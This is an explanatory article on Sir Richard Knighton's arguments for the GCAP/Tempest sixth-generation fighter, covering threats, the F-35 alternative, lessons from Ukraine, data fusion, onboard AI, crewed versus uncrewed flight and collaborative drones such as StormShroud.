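# Sir Richard Knighton on GCAP, Tempest and AI in sixth-generation combat air

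## Knighton, the programme and his case for a new fighter

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is a joint project of the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan to develop a new fighter aircraft and bring it into service by 2035. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the professional head of the British armed forces since September 2025, helped start the British effort behind it in 2014, before the programme had its present name. He publicly made the military case for it while he led the Royal Air Force (RAF) from 2023 to 2025.

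Knighton is an aerosystems engineer and, according to his *Chief of the Defence Staff speech* (2025), a Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering. In 2014 he was on the team that set up the UK's future combat air programme. Richard Berthon, who later directed the programme, credited him with launching its technology initiative in 2016, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). By 2019 Knighton was Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for military capability. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists him as the RAF's Deputy Commander for Capability and People, his last post before he became Chief of the Air Staff, the head of the RAF, later in 2023. He took over as Chief of the Defence Staff on 2 September 2025. He has known the programme since it began, but he is not a disinterested judge of it because he helped set it up.

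### GCAP, Tempest and FCAS

GCAP is the international programme, and Tempest is the British name for the crewed fighter it is to produce. The UK's Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is the national programme around Tempest. France, Germany and Spain use the same name for a separate project, which suffered a "significant setback" in 2026, according to Shephard's *Canadian observer status reinforces GCAP’s strength in emerging ‘middle power’ bloc*. Manufacturers and air forces call the new aircraft "sixth-generation", a loose label for fighters that come after the American F-35.

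The British, Italian and Japanese leaders launched GCAP in December 2022 with a *Joint Leaders' Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan). They promised an equal partnership that would share costs and benefits and support each country's ability to design, deliver and upgrade combat aircraft. The three governments run the programme through the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO). Edgewing, a joint company of BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement Company, designs the fighter. It opened its first engineering site, in Turin, in October 2026, with British and Japanese sites to follow (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*).

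The new fighter is to replace the Eurofighter Typhoon in Britain and Italy and the F-2 in Japan, according to Breaking Defense's *UK ‘needs’ GCAP future fighter*. For the RAF, that means replacing most of its fast jets. Knighton's predecessor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Michael Wigston, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in February 2023 that the service had 137 Typhoons, about 100 of them in the fleet available to squadrons, and 29 F-35s, with the F-35 fleet due to reach 47 by 2025.

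### The Trenchard lecture

Knighton set out his argument most fully in November 2024, in the annual Trenchard lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. A new government had begun a defence review, and the Armed Forces Minister, Luke Pollard, had declined to make a long-term commitment to GCAP in case it prejudged the result. Breaking Defense noted that ministers had by then reportedly agreed to go ahead but had not yet announced it. Knighton said he had given the reviewers three operational priorities for the RAF, the first of which was control of the air.

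Knighton's argument begins with that priority. In the Royal Air Force's *CAS Lord Trenchard Memorial Speech* (2024), he said British forces had enjoyed air supremacy throughout his career, at least above about 10,000 feet. The RAF had spent 25 years or more adapting to wars in the Balkans, the Middle East and Afghanistan, where no enemy could seriously contest control of the air. Against a major power, it would have to fight for that control. Losing it would also harm the other services, because armies and navies need some safety from air attack before they can move or take the initiative. Knighton pointed to Ukraine, where neither side had gained effective control of the air, as an example of the consequences.

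He then turned to what an opponent would bring to that fight. China's J-20 and Russia's Su-57 are stealth fighters, whose shape and materials reduce the radar energy they reflect. China's PL-15 is a long-range air-to-air missile. Stealth and long-range missiles are more dangerous together, because an enemy that is detected late and can shoot from far away may leave a pilot no chance to fire first.

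Knighton contrasted these with the age of the RAF's own fighters. The Typhoon was designed in the 1980s and the F-35 in the 1990s. He did not call either obsolete. The Typhoon was to receive a new radar, better defensive equipment and new weapons, and if its service life were extended somewhat, it could "bridge to GCAP". The F-35 had its own multinational upgrade programme. He expected the E-7 radar aircraft and the Protector drone to arrive by the end of 2025. The RAF would then have roughly the force it would have to fight with until GCAP entered service, with uncrewed aircraft the main addition he foresaw. He expected GCAP "later in the next decade", a less precise date than the official 2035, and said that the RAF could not stand still for the next 15 years.

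Knighton concluded from this that planning for the next generation had to happen now. His argument about lead times is sound, because a fighter takes well over a decade to develop and an air force that waits until its present aircraft are outclassed has waited too long. His point about design dates is weaker. The decade in which an aircraft was designed is a poor guide to the radar, software and missiles it carries 30 years later, as his own list of upgrades shows, and the J-20 and Su-57 first flew around 2010, only a few years after the F-35. The more important question is how far the older airframes can be improved, and Knighton largely left that open in the lecture.

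### From threat to requirement

Knighton had given a more technical account nine months earlier, in February 2024, when the House of Commons Defence Committee asked him when the public would see the design. He explained that planners start with the threat from potential adversaries and the likely course of technology. He said adversaries were learning to detect aircraft at greater distances, by radar over a wider band of frequencies and by infrared, which picks up heat, while their own stealth aircraft were becoming harder to detect. He added that the PL-15 missile was already in service and that China was developing it into the PL-17.

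He drew three physical requirements from this. The new aircraft needs a lower signature over a broader range, making it harder for sensors to detect. It also needs to fly farther and carry more payload, so that it can take a larger, longer-range air-to-air missile. He added a fourth requirement, the fusion of information from many sensors, which he regards as the defining feature of a sixth-generation aircraft.

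Each of these is difficult to engineer. The distance at which a given radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects back. To halve the detection distance, designers must therefore cut the reflection to one sixteenth. Shapes that work well against a fighter's short-wavelength radar work less well against some ground radars, which use longer wavelengths. Fuel and missiles have to go inside the aircraft because anything under the wings reflects radar, so more range and bigger weapons require a bigger airframe. Knighton told the MPs that the laws of physics always force some compromise.

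That is partly why he values Italy and Japan as partners. Italy flies both the Typhoon and the F-35, as Britain does, and Japan flies the F-35. Knighton thought this shared experience had produced "quite a strong consensus" about what the aircraft must do and where the partners could compromise. Berthon told the same hearing that mismatched requirements are usually what undermines international projects. By then the three countries had agreed a joint requirements document. Agreement among partners makes an aircraft easier to build, but they could still have misjudged the threat.

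Much of the equipment on Knighton's list is Chinese, while the UK's defence policy puts NATO and Russia first. In 2024 he addressed this gap by pointing to proliferation. He told the committee that at a recent arms fair in Saudi Arabia, China had shown the J-31, a stealth fighter for export, and Russia had shown the Su-75. British pilots might therefore meet such aircraft in the hands of other countries. This is plausible, but it makes the size of the danger depend on sales that had not yet happened. Speaking about Russia in December 2025, Knighton defined a threat as capability combined with intent. His case for the fighter is almost entirely about capability, which is easier to measure than intent and may be all that a planner can use for an aircraft that should serve for decades.

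### A national endeavour

In February 2024 Gavin Robinson, an MP, used the phrase "national endeavour" to describe Italy's attitude to GCAP. Knighton told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the UK saw the programme in exactly the same way. He said it would meet future threats as the Typhoon aged, build deep relations with Japan and Italy, sustain many thousands of jobs and keep British engineering among the best in the world. He called it vital to the country's security and to "our status as a first-world military".

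Apart from status, which is a weak reason to buy an aircraft, the reasons on Knighton's list explain why he wants a commitment that outlasts governments. An alliance and a design industry take longer to build than a squadron, and a single cancelled budget can end both. He also expected more countries to join. Young, Hepher and Plucinska (2026) reported in *New British prime minister gains early defense win with Canada fighter jet* that Canada became an observer in July 2026, the first expansion beyond the three founders. This only partly bears out his forecast, because an observer is not yet a partner or a customer.

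### Why not more F-35s?

Part of Knighton's RUSI lecture could be used to argue against his own conclusion. He said that continuing upgrades would let the F-35 "overmatch our adversaries well into the future". If so, the RAF could avoid the risks of developing a new aircraft by replacing its Typhoons with more F-35s, which it already flies and maintains and which are still in production.

His direct reply was that the two aircraft are to work together. According to the lecture that the Royal Air Force published, GCAP is meant to "complement and enhance" the F-35, not replace it. That alone does not justify a second type of fighter, which could complement the first and still be poor value. The requirements he gave MPs provide a reason, because a longer-range missile may need a larger weapons bay, and a software upgrade cannot enlarge the F-35's. Space is especially limited in Britain's F-35B,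 the version that can land vertically, because its lift fan takes up room that other versions use for fuel. The F-35A, which needs an ordinary runway, has more range and larger bays, so Britain could close part of the gap with GCAP by buying that version instead.

The better answer is control over the aircraft after purchase. Knighton admitted in the lecture that the F-35's upgrade programme "has some challenges right now", and Britain cannot settle those by itself. With an aircraft of its own design, it could decide what to change and when. At the 2024 hearing, James Cartlidge, then Minister for Defence Procurement, made this argument more plainly than Knighton did, saying that a home industry would let Britain keep servicing and supporting its aircraft in a time of heightened conflict. The Commons Defence Committee likewise put national sovereignty first among the programme's promised benefits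 in its January 2025 report, *Global Combat Air Program GCAP*, followed by industry and alliances.

Later events have strengthened that argument, though Knighton has discussed them cautiously. In June 2026 a peer asked him whether the United States might become a less dependable ally. According to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), he defended the relationship between the two militaries but said NATO should not count on American forces reaching Europe if a war broke out in the Far East. He drew no conclusion about the F-35. At the same session he warned against too much national preference in procurement, because governments that insist on spending their money at home get less for it. He said Britain would have to accept buying some weapons from Germany or the United States. That advice is consistent with GCAP, a joint purchase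 with allies, and also leaves room for the F-35.

Knighton did not compare a force that includes GCAP with a larger force of F-35s at the same cost, either in the lecture or to the MPs in 2024. Without that comparison, an outsider cannot tell how much extra military capability the new fighter would buy. His case is therefore incomplete on military grounds alone, though it holds up well if Britain wants to remain a country that designs fighters.

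### Ukraine and the cheap drone

The war in Ukraine raises a different doubt, because small drones, many of them cheap, have changed the fighting there. Crewed aircraft on both sides have had to keep clear of enemy air defences. In June 2026, Baroness Blackstone asked Knighton what he could save on conventional warfare to spend more on the new kind.

Knighton sees the same war as a warning against going without air power. In the 2024 lecture he gave the example of glide bombs, which have wings and can be released far from their targets. He said Ukraine could not shield itself from the 30,000 that had fallen in the Kursk region, and needed to strike the aircraft that carried them, on the ground or in the air. On this view, drones have filled a gap left because neither air force could control the air, and a country that can control the air should not plan to fight without doing so.

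He went further in July 2025, in his *Chief of the Air Staff speech at Global Air & Space Chiefs' Conference* (2025), where he called the conflict "a 19th Century war, fought with 20th Century tactics and 21st Century weapons" and said NATO should not expect to fight this way. He argued that Russia treats air power as support for its army, whereas Western forces put it at the centre. He also said that Russia failed to combine its air, land, cyber and space operations at the start of the invasion, so its forces hit and jammed one another. Two months later, at the DSEI arms fair in London, Knighton (2025), in *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton speech at DSEI*, added that remarkable innovation had not proved decisive for either side. Neither speech mentions GCAP, but both are relevant to the case for it because he rejected the idea that the use of drones in Ukraine means the end of the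 expensive fighter.

Knighton told Baroness Blackstone, at the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, that the future lies in a blend of drones and other systems. He said President Zelensky was still discussing the supply of British Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which fly farther than cheap drones and do things that drones cannot. He also cited NATO experiments, without giving figures, in which an attack helicopter with a set of drones did much better than either the helicopter or the drones alone. That result supports keeping some crewed aircraft but is of little help in deciding which fighter to buy.

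The argument that "we would not fight like that" holds only if NATO has the choice, and it may not. Knighton has made this point himself. In the 2024 lecture he said that those who gamble on quick wars usually end up in long and costly ones, and at DSEI he told industry that if Britain did not win quickly it must be able to sustain the fight and adapt faster than the enemy. Numbers matter in a long war. In his July 2025 speech he recalled Tom Clancy's novel *Red Storm Rising*, in which NATO loses more than a dozen of its most advanced aircraft on the first mission, and said the air forces of the 1980s had the mass to bear such losses. In the 2024 lecture he put the RAF at seven Typhoon squadrons and two of F-35s, with a third to come. He relies on cheaper uncrewed aircraft to make up the difference, and so concedes a good part of the drone advocates' argument.

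Ukraine's success in holding off the Russian air force is also awkward for Knighton's case. He told the peers in June 2026 that Ukraine had moved its air defences before Russia could hit them, which gave it some control of the air. Ground-based missiles provided much of that control. They can keep enemy aircraft out but cannot clear the way for friendly ones, and Knighton wants a stealthier, longer-ranged fighter to do that. He cites the 2025 operations in Iran as an example of what advanced air power can achieve, but they do not settle whether NATO needs a new aircraft to achieve it, because Iran's defences were weaker than Russia's and the attackers flew existing types, including the F-35.

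After a visit to Ukraine, Knighton said in the lecture that the cycle of measure and countermeasure there could be as short as three weeks. GCAP's partners, by contrast, agreed their requirements more than a decade before the aircraft is due. Knighton's remedy for the RAF as a whole was to test less and accept lower standards of assured performance, and he judged that existing regulations already gave commanders much of the freedom to do so. That may suit a drone or a software update, but it is much harder to apply to a crewed fighter's shape, fuel capacity or weapons bay size, which the designers must fix years before they know what threats it will face.

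## Data fusion, onboard AI and whether Tempest needs a pilot

Data fusion was the last of the four requirements Knighton gave the Defence Committee in February 2024, and he called it "really the difference with a sixth-generation aircraft". Fusion relies on software, which engineers can rewrite long after they have fixed a fighter's shape. Officials and companies tend to discuss fusion together with artificial intelligence and uncrewed flight, although an aircraft can have any of these without the others.

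Data fusion combines reports from many sensors, on and off the aircraft, into one picture. Much of it uses decades-old statistical methods that need no AI. An AI adviser uses that picture to suggest where to point a sensor or which weapon to use, and leaves the decision to the pilot. An optionally crewed aircraft has a cockpit but can fly with no one in it. A fully uncrewed aircraft has no cockpit, and either a person on the ground flies it over a radio link or its own software does. Knighton was firm about data fusion but much more cautious about flying without a pilot on board.

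### How fusion works

Not everyone accepts that fusion marks a new generation. Two weeks after Knighton's hearing, Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, called "sixth generation" a marketing gimmick. According to the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2024), he expected a stealthy, fairly long-ranged aircraft with "some sensor fusion features", roughly comparable to American fifth-generation types. The F-35 already fuses data from its own sensors and from other F-35s. In *Global Combat Air Programme*, De Guida and Sanders (2025), officers who work on GCAP's requirements, credit the F-35 with great success at sharing information within a formation, and see the advance in extending that sharing to ships, satellites, ground forces and cyber units. The difference Knighton described is therefore one of degree, though it could be large.

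Data fusion begins with sensors that have different strengths. A radar measures distance well and direction less well. An infrared sensor measures direction precisely but cannot measure distance directly. A passive receiver picks up another aircraft's radar signals and can often identify the type of radar that sent them.

The computer first puts all these reports on the same clock and the same map, correcting for the jet's own movement. The alignment has to be exact, because two fighters closing at 600 metres a second get 300 metres closer in half a second. The computer then works out which reports belong to the same object. If the gap between a radar contact and an infrared contact is small compared with the expected error of both sensors, it treats them as one aircraft.

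Next it combines the measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. If two independent sensors have typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂, the best estimate weights each reading by 1/σ², and the combined error is 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). Suppose that at 100 kilometres a radar's direction error amounts to 870 metres and an infrared sensor's to 87 metres. The combined error is about 86.6 metres, hardly better than infrared alone. The main gain comes from combining the infrared sensor's direction with the radar's distance, which gives a more accurate position than either sensor could alone.

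Finally, the computer estimates what the object is from its speed, heat, radio emissions and any reply to an electronic identity check. It shows the pilot the result, passes it to friendly aircraft and repeats the cycle continuously. On an undated page about Tempest, the RAF describes an aircraft that automatically cross-checks information from its sensors and shares it through a "combat cloud", a network that links aircraft.

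Sharing data introduces its own errors. If one radar report reaches a jet by two routes and the computer treats the copies as independent sightings, it will overstate how reliable the track is. It may also combine two aircraft flying close together into a single track. A pilot with a clean display may not notice either error.

The programme still has to test much of this in the air. Leonardo, which leads the British work on sensors, plans to use Excalibur, a converted Boeing 757 airliner with a fighter's nose. In July 2026 the company's Andrew Howard said that modelling gave engineers confidence in "very high 90 per cent" of the sensors' performance but could not cover the rest. According to BAE Systems' *Team Tempest* (2026), engineers will sit in the cabin and adjust the sensors during flight. Excalibur was flying by then but had not begun work with the new equipment.

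### What the AI would do

Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, has a role in parts of this process. In *Global Combat Air Programme* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, the defence minister Maria Eagle named three uses: to task sensors, triage data and analyse combat situations more quickly.

Tasking a sensor means choosing where it looks, for how long and whether to transmit. A radar that searches widely finds more, but its signals can reveal the jet. De Guida and Sanders describe the same tension between staying connected and staying hidden. Triage means picking out the few reports that matter from far more than a person could read. To analyse a fight, the software might estimate which opponent will be able to shoot first, or what a sudden turn means.

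The missile company MBDA is working on the next step. Chris Allard, who runs its part of the British programme, described algorithms that look for the best response to a threat and the best moment to use it. According to BAE Systems' transcript, he said MBDA had tested them in its Stevenage laboratories with a human operator taking part, but he gave no results. The RAF page also mentions virtual assistants and a helmet that would replace every physical dial and screen.

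All of these are aids to a pilot, and official descriptions of the aircraft present them that way. A pilot can still catch some of the software's errors, but these aids make others hard to detect. Someone who sees only what the software has selected, in the order the software ranked it, cannot easily check the selection. If the software has discarded the report that would have shown an airliner, the pilot will decide in good faith on a false picture.

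### Knighton's answer on the pilot

At the same hearing Richard Drax, an MP, asked Knighton whether there could one day be an unmanned Tempest. Knighton replied that the current design was crewed but could change as technology evolved. He said the partners had to deliver by 2035, and the technology for flying without a pilot carried risk, particularly in certification. The aircraft would therefore be crewed "in the short term", but he could "absolutely" see an uncrewed version in the longer term.

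He took the date as given, and a fixed date favours the familiar design. His argument requires only that the partners intend to meet the date, whether or not they can. Berthon told the same hearing that they had agreed to put time ahead of cost and performance.

Knighton's point about certification was well founded. To certify an aircraft, engineers must show a regulator evidence that it is safe to fly. With conventional flight software, they can trace each requirement to a piece of code and a test. A trained neural network doesn't have separate code for each thing it does, so they must show that it behaves well across more situations than they can list. The pilot is also the last safeguard when a sensor fails or another aircraft strays into the aircraft's path. Without a pilot, software that used to assist becomes responsible for safety.

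Even the process for a crewed aircraft is unfamiliar. BAE Systems is building a piloted demonstrator to test technology for GCAP. Tony Godbold, who directs the company's work on the programme, said it would be the first fast jet that either the company or the Ministry of Defence had taken through the current military rules from first principles. Using an AI pilot, which is unproven, would put the programme's deadline at greater risk.

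No one has published a comparison that would test this argument. The question Eagle answered in December 2024 was about the delivery timelines of a crewed and an uncrewed Tempest. She replied that the ministry had made no separate estimates because it was concentrating on an aircraft that would begin with both a pilot and substantial AI. Modelling of the cost and time needed for safety, training and certification was still under way. Knighton is probably right that a pilot is the quicker choice, but ten months after he said so the government had no figures to check his claim against. An uncrewed design would also save some work because it needs no ejection seat, oxygen supply or canopy.

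Knighton's reasoning holds only for a limited time, because it rests on the state of technology and the closeness of 2035. It offers no reason of principle for a human pilot. Berthon came closer to offering one. He told the MPs that relying only on uncrewed aircraft would be "foolhardy at this point in time", because GCAP would operate in hugely contested airspace and the use of force there required humans. Even if a regulator were satisfied that an aircraft would not crash, a government could still refuse to let it choose a target. Berthon's objection could therefore outlast Knighton's, although by saying "at this point in time" he allowed that his view might change.

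Berthon also cited analysis which found that the system still needed a crewed aircraft at its centre, and said that Britain's peers and main adversaries had reached the same view. RUSI's *Gambling Responsibly and the UK Tempest Programme* also notes that Britain shares this judgement with other major powers. Their agreement is some evidence that a crewed aircraft is needed, but air forces led largely by pilots may also share a bias towards crewed aircraft.

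### Optional seats and last fighters

Tempest's supporters had not always been so definite about the cockpit. On its page, the RAF promises "scalable autonomy", with manned, unmanned and optionally manned modes, but gives no date for any of them. This fits Knighton's longer-term forecast. An optionally crewed jet can fly a dangerous mission without a pilot, but it still has to carry a cockpit and an escape system, so it cannot be as small or as cheap as an aircraft designed without them.

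Bronk had gone further in 2020 and asked whether Britain should build a piloted jet at all. In *Combat Air Choices for the UK Government*, he asked how the country could afford a coherent force while keeping an industry able to design combat aircraft. He wrote that Tempest was "not necessarily going to involve" a piloted or optionally piloted replacement for the Typhoon, in a passage that appears in RUSI's *Awash in technology hook-ups, Team Tempest longs for steady partners*. RUSI's *Can The UK Afford To Develop Its Tempest Optionally-Manned Stealth Fighter?* (2020) gives his alternative, which was to buy more stealth jets in the short term and turn Tempest into a more affordable uncrewed system.

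By March 2024 the three governments had chosen otherwise, and Bronk told the Lords committee that every allied air force expected to need piloted aircraft in 2040. He also said that Britain could stay in the business by building uncrewed aircraft, but that these would support fewer jobs than a full fighter programme, which Knighton's answer on crewing does not mention. Tempest has a cockpit partly for industrial reasons that better AI will not remove.

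Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, Knighton's successor as head of the RAF, has since called the GCAP jet "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build", according to Forces News' *Airpower*, which quoted his remarks to the Telegraph in November 2026. Smyth was referring to the aircraft that come after GCAP, whereas Knighton had been talking about GCAP itself losing its pilot. The two forecasts are compatible, but only Knighton's would affect how engineers design the current aircraft.

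Smyth has been franker than Knighton about what a machine does better. In his Trenchard lecture in October 2026, he noted that AI does not tire or lose consciousness at nine times the force of gravity. Forces News' *Are RAF's Top Guns heading for extinction?* also reports his account of AI models that fought each other in a simulator for 14 days and gathered what their makers regarded as 50 years of human combat experience. Such simulations can help develop tactics, but simulated opponents behave as their programmers allow, and real sensors return noisier data. Smyth preferred to pair the AI with a human.

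### A jammed jet meets a stranger

One example shows where these arguments differ. Suppose a Tempest is on patrol, an enemy has jammed its data links, and its sensors detect an aircraft that does not respond to the electronic identity check. The aircraft may be hostile, a friendly one with a broken transponder, or an airliner off course.

The jet loses reports from other aircraft, so fusion can use only the jet's own sensors and the picture becomes less certain. An AI adviser can still estimate how likely each explanation is and suggest a manoeuvre that would give the infrared sensor a better view. The pilot can fly closer and look. Bronk told the Lords that on such intercepts a pilot may need to read the body language of the person in the other cockpit, or see whether passengers are signalling through the windows.

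The jamming would immediately cut a remotely piloted aircraft off from its pilot, leaving it to go home, circle or carry on under instructions loaded before take-off. An autonomous aircraft could continue, but its performance would depend on how well its designers had foreseen the encounter. Bronk listed things that Russian and Chinese pilots do fairly regularly, such as locking on with a fire-control radar, dropping flares alongside or crossing the nose with afterburners lit. Software must not mistake these for an attack, but it also must not be so passive that an enemy can easily outmanoeuvre the aircraft and shoot it down. With an optionally crewed jet, the commander would have had to decide before take-off whether to put a pilot aboard, without knowing that the other aircraft would appear.

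Having a person on board also gives both sides more reason to hold fire, because shooting down the aircraft could kill someone. Bronk recalled that when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft worth about $230 million, the American reaction was fairly minimal.

In a major war, the same meeting could happen with the aircraft 100 kilometres apart and both carrying long-range missiles. The pilot could not see into the other cockpit and would depend on the same fused picture as an autonomous aircraft, and a few seconds of thought might be fatal. Bronk expected missions deep inside enemy missile zones to become "ever more uncrewed", and thought crewed aircraft would last longest in less intense work such as air policing. His view is hard to reconcile with that of Berthon, who gave heavily contested airspace as his reason for needing humans.

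Bronk's account is more persuasive on this point. A pilot is most useful where the situation is ambiguous and a mistake could start a war, and less useful in the high-end battle Knighton wants the aircraft for. Two things still favour a pilot in that battle. Bronk thought at least some crewed fighters would have to enter the dangerous zones, and De Guida and Sanders want the jet to adapt its plan when it is cut off from headquarters, like a quarterback directing an American football team on the field. That takes judgement on board, and in 2024 nobody had demonstrated a machine capable of it.

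### Accountability and the six-month rule

Knighton spoke about AI again in June 2026, as Chief of the Defence Staff, to software engineers and investors. *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (Knighton, 2026) did not name GCAP or Tempest, so anything it implies for the fighter is an inference. He compared AI's potential to the internet's. To show how fast AI was improving, he cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. AI models scored about 9% on it when it came out in early 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released the day before he spoke, had reached almost 60%. He admitted to being swayed by the "doomsters" and secretly hoping progress might slow, but said that even if it did, existing models could already transform warfare.

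British policy remains that "humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions", especially decisions to kill, and Knighton said defence would not compromise on this. He also expected adversaries to use AI in illegal and unethical ways, and wanted Britain and its allies to stay ahead of them.

A commander who sends an autonomous aircraft into a defined area, with rules about what it may attack, can be accountable for the result, so accountability does not require a pilot on board. Knighton promised human involvement appropriate to the context, which could mean a person at the controls or one who set the limits hours earlier. In the same speech he praised naval trials of vessels that can act "without any human input". His policy on accountability is therefore compatible with Tempest flying with or without a pilot, and those who want to keep the pilot need Berthon's argument or Bronk's.

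Knighton demanded that the armed forces update their assumptions about AI's capabilities every six months. GCAP's partners agreed the aircraft's requirements in early 2024 and plan to bring it into service in 2035, so his rule would require more than 20 updates in between. His own judgement about the pilot should be updated too, because he based it on technology as it stood in February 2024. The speech does not show whether he would now put the risk lower.

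The scores he quoted are only a loose guide to that risk. Models such as Claude run on large computers in data centres, which a fighter cannot reach when its communications are jammed, so the jet's AI must work within the processing power, electricity and cooling available on board. A written exam also tests little of what a pilot does. Still, general progress in AI makes it unsafe to assume that its limits in 2024 will still apply in 2035.

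In its January 2025 report, the Defence Committee quoted a warning from the Royal Aeronautical Society that the needs of 2035 are certain to differ from those planners foresee now, and that the aircraft could be obsolete on delivery unless each part can adapt quickly. The MPs recommended that ministers future-proof GCAP so it could incorporate Britain's advances in AI and counter those of its adversaries. The government agreed in its reply, published that March in the committee's special report *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025), and promised a design that supports "continuous spiral upgrades", meaning small, frequent improvements instead of one large refit.

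### What an open architecture can change

That promise relies on an open system architecture, a set of published rules for how the aircraft's software modules and equipment connect. Berthon compared it to an iPhone's operating system. A company that follows the rules can write, for example, a new program for identifying aircraft without rebuilding the programs around it. Britain has its own version, called PYRAMID.

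The greatest saving comes from separating the software that flies the aircraft from the software that runs its sensors and weapons. Tony Osborne of Aviation Week magazine told the Lords committee that Sweden had done this well with its Gripen fighter. If an upgrade leaves the flight-critical software unchanged, engineers don't need to recertify it. This is a good answer to the six-month problem for data fusion and AI advice, since both belong mostly with the sensor and weapon software.

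Separating mission software from flight-critical software speeds up most upgrades, but it would help much less with Knighton's uncrewed version. Designers could confine the tactical AI to the mission computer and let trusted flight software reject any dangerous command. However, the system that handles emergencies in place of a pilot would itself be flight-critical, and the regulator would have to examine it in full.

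Osborne said in 2024 that he knew of no aircraft using PYRAMID, and that it was unclear how open such systems really are. Bronk observed that manufacturers earn much of their income from maintaining and upgrading fighters, and that governments like to keep the work at home, so neither has much reason to open that work to every competitor. He thought British regulators could approve software faster if they changed their approach. Air Commodore Lowe, then the programme's director at the ministry, called software "a big delivery risk" in an undated RAF article on Tempest's millions of lines of code.

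Even the pace that industry hopes for is well short of Knighton's. Allard said that fitting a new weapon to an aircraft can take years, and that MBDA wanted to cut this to 18 months, or three of Knighton's six-month cycles. Software updates alone should be faster, until they need more than the hardware can provide. Howard described the aim as strong hardware with a very long life, so that new software can keep the aircraft relevant. That works only if the designers leave enough spare computing power, electricity and cooling now for programs that nobody has written yet. De Guida and Sanders point out that a sensor's range depends on its size and power, which both compete for room in the airframe, and later software upgrades cannot add room.

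## Flying with uncrewed aircraft

A fighter with no room for another sensor or missile can work with an uncrewed aircraft that carries one. The RAF calls this an autonomous collaborative platform (ACP). Americans call it a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), and British ministers have begun to use that name too. Knighton wants such aircraft to protect crewed jets and to make up for how few crewed jets the RAF can afford.

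### Three tiers

Richard Drax asked Knighton in February 2024 how uncrewed aircraft would fit into the RAF, and in what ratio to crewed ones. Knighton did not give a ratio, but told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the RAF sorted uncrewed aircraft into three tiers by cost and capability. Tier 1 aircraft are small, disposable and cost hundreds of thousands of pounds each. Tier 2 aircraft are "attritable", meaning they would sometimes return and the RAF could tolerate losing them, though less easily as the price rose. Tier 3 aircraft should return every time. Knighton likened them to Taranis, an experimental British stealth drone from about 15 years earlier.

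The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, published in 2024, uses the same tiers but defines tier 2, the middle one, as aircraft that the RAF expects to survive their missions. Knighton said only that they would come back sometimes. The difference affects how many the RAF must buy, because an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of loss on each mission lasts ten missions on average, while one with an even chance of loss lasts two.

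Knighton wanted to start with tier 1 because the RAF's analysis showed it offered the most operational benefit for its cost. The Ministry of Defence had reached a similar view in June 2022, when it cancelled Mosquito, a project to build a demonstrator for a larger uncrewed combat aircraft, and said that smaller, cheaper ones looked like better value. Knighton described Mosquito as a good investment in learning and said that the RAF stopped it once it had learned enough. That account is generous, but stopping early did leave the RAF free to try something cheaper. He expected experience with small drones to show "where the price point is that makes sense" for bigger ones.

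He expected small drones to be used first for electronic warfare, jamming enemy air defences so that Typhoons could get past a threat or closer to a target. A small jammer can do this if it flies close enough, because the strength of its signal falls with the square of the distance. At 10 kilometres from a radar, it has the same effect as a jammer 100 times as powerful at 100 kilometres. Flying that close is dangerous, so the aircraft has to be cheap.

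### The high-low mix

In a November 2024 lecture published by the Royal Air Force, Knighton said that even a force of F-35s and GCAP fighters would need autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) to defeat the threats he expected. He called this combination of a few very capable aircraft and many cheaper ones a "high-low mix", and said it was the most cost-effective way to get the numbers needed to win. He also called that autumn "the last safe moment" for Britain to commit to ACPs if it wanted to keep its lead and win a share of the market.

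The government has since adopted the phrase. In the *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* of June 2026, ministers promised a "high-low" force across all the services. The principle is reasonable, but whether a mix is the "most cost-effective" depends on the quantities, and Knighton has not said publicly how many cheap aircraft should accompany each expensive one.

A made-up example shows what the claim depends on. Suppose four jets attack a well-defended target, each jet costs £100 million, and each has a 2% chance of being shot down. Jamming drones halve that chance to 1%. The drones save money if

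d × c < J × (p₀ − p₁) × C

where d is the number of drones lost, c the price of a drone, J the number of jets, p₀ and p₁ the chance of losing each jet without and with the drones, and C the price of a jet. The right-hand side is 4 × 0.01 × £100 million, or £4 million.

The RAF's first purchase gives a rough price for the drone. The government put an initial £19 million into its StormShroud jamming drones, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister hails game changing UK-made RAF drones*, and FlightGlobal reported an order for 24. That comes to about £800,000 each, although the money may also have paid for ground equipment. At that price one jet costs as much as 125 drones, but the mission breaks even at five lost drones because the jets would usually have come home anyway. Sending six drones leaves the RAF £1.6 million better off on average if three are lost, but £800,000 worse off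 if all six are.

The jet's price is an assumption, and a minister told the same hearing in February 2024 that even the F-35B's price varied from batch to batch. The drones' effect on the jets' survival matters at least as much. If the drones cut the risk of losing a jet only from 2% to 1.8%, the saving pays for one drone, but if strong defences put the risk at 10% and the drones cut it to 5%, the saving pays for 25. The RAF has not published figures for this effect. The calculation also leaves out the pilot's life, the years it takes to replace a trained pilot or a fighter, and the value of hitting the target, all of which favour sending the drones.

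### StormShroud

Knighton told MPs in February 2024 that he expected a usable ACP within a year, and in November he promised one by the end of the financial year on 31 March 2025. In his *Chief of the Air Staff speech* (2025) he said his team had delivered StormShroud that April, with "a different attitude towards risk". FlightGlobal dates the declaration of a "minimum deployable capability" to 1 April, about six weeks later than his first forecast and a day later than his second.

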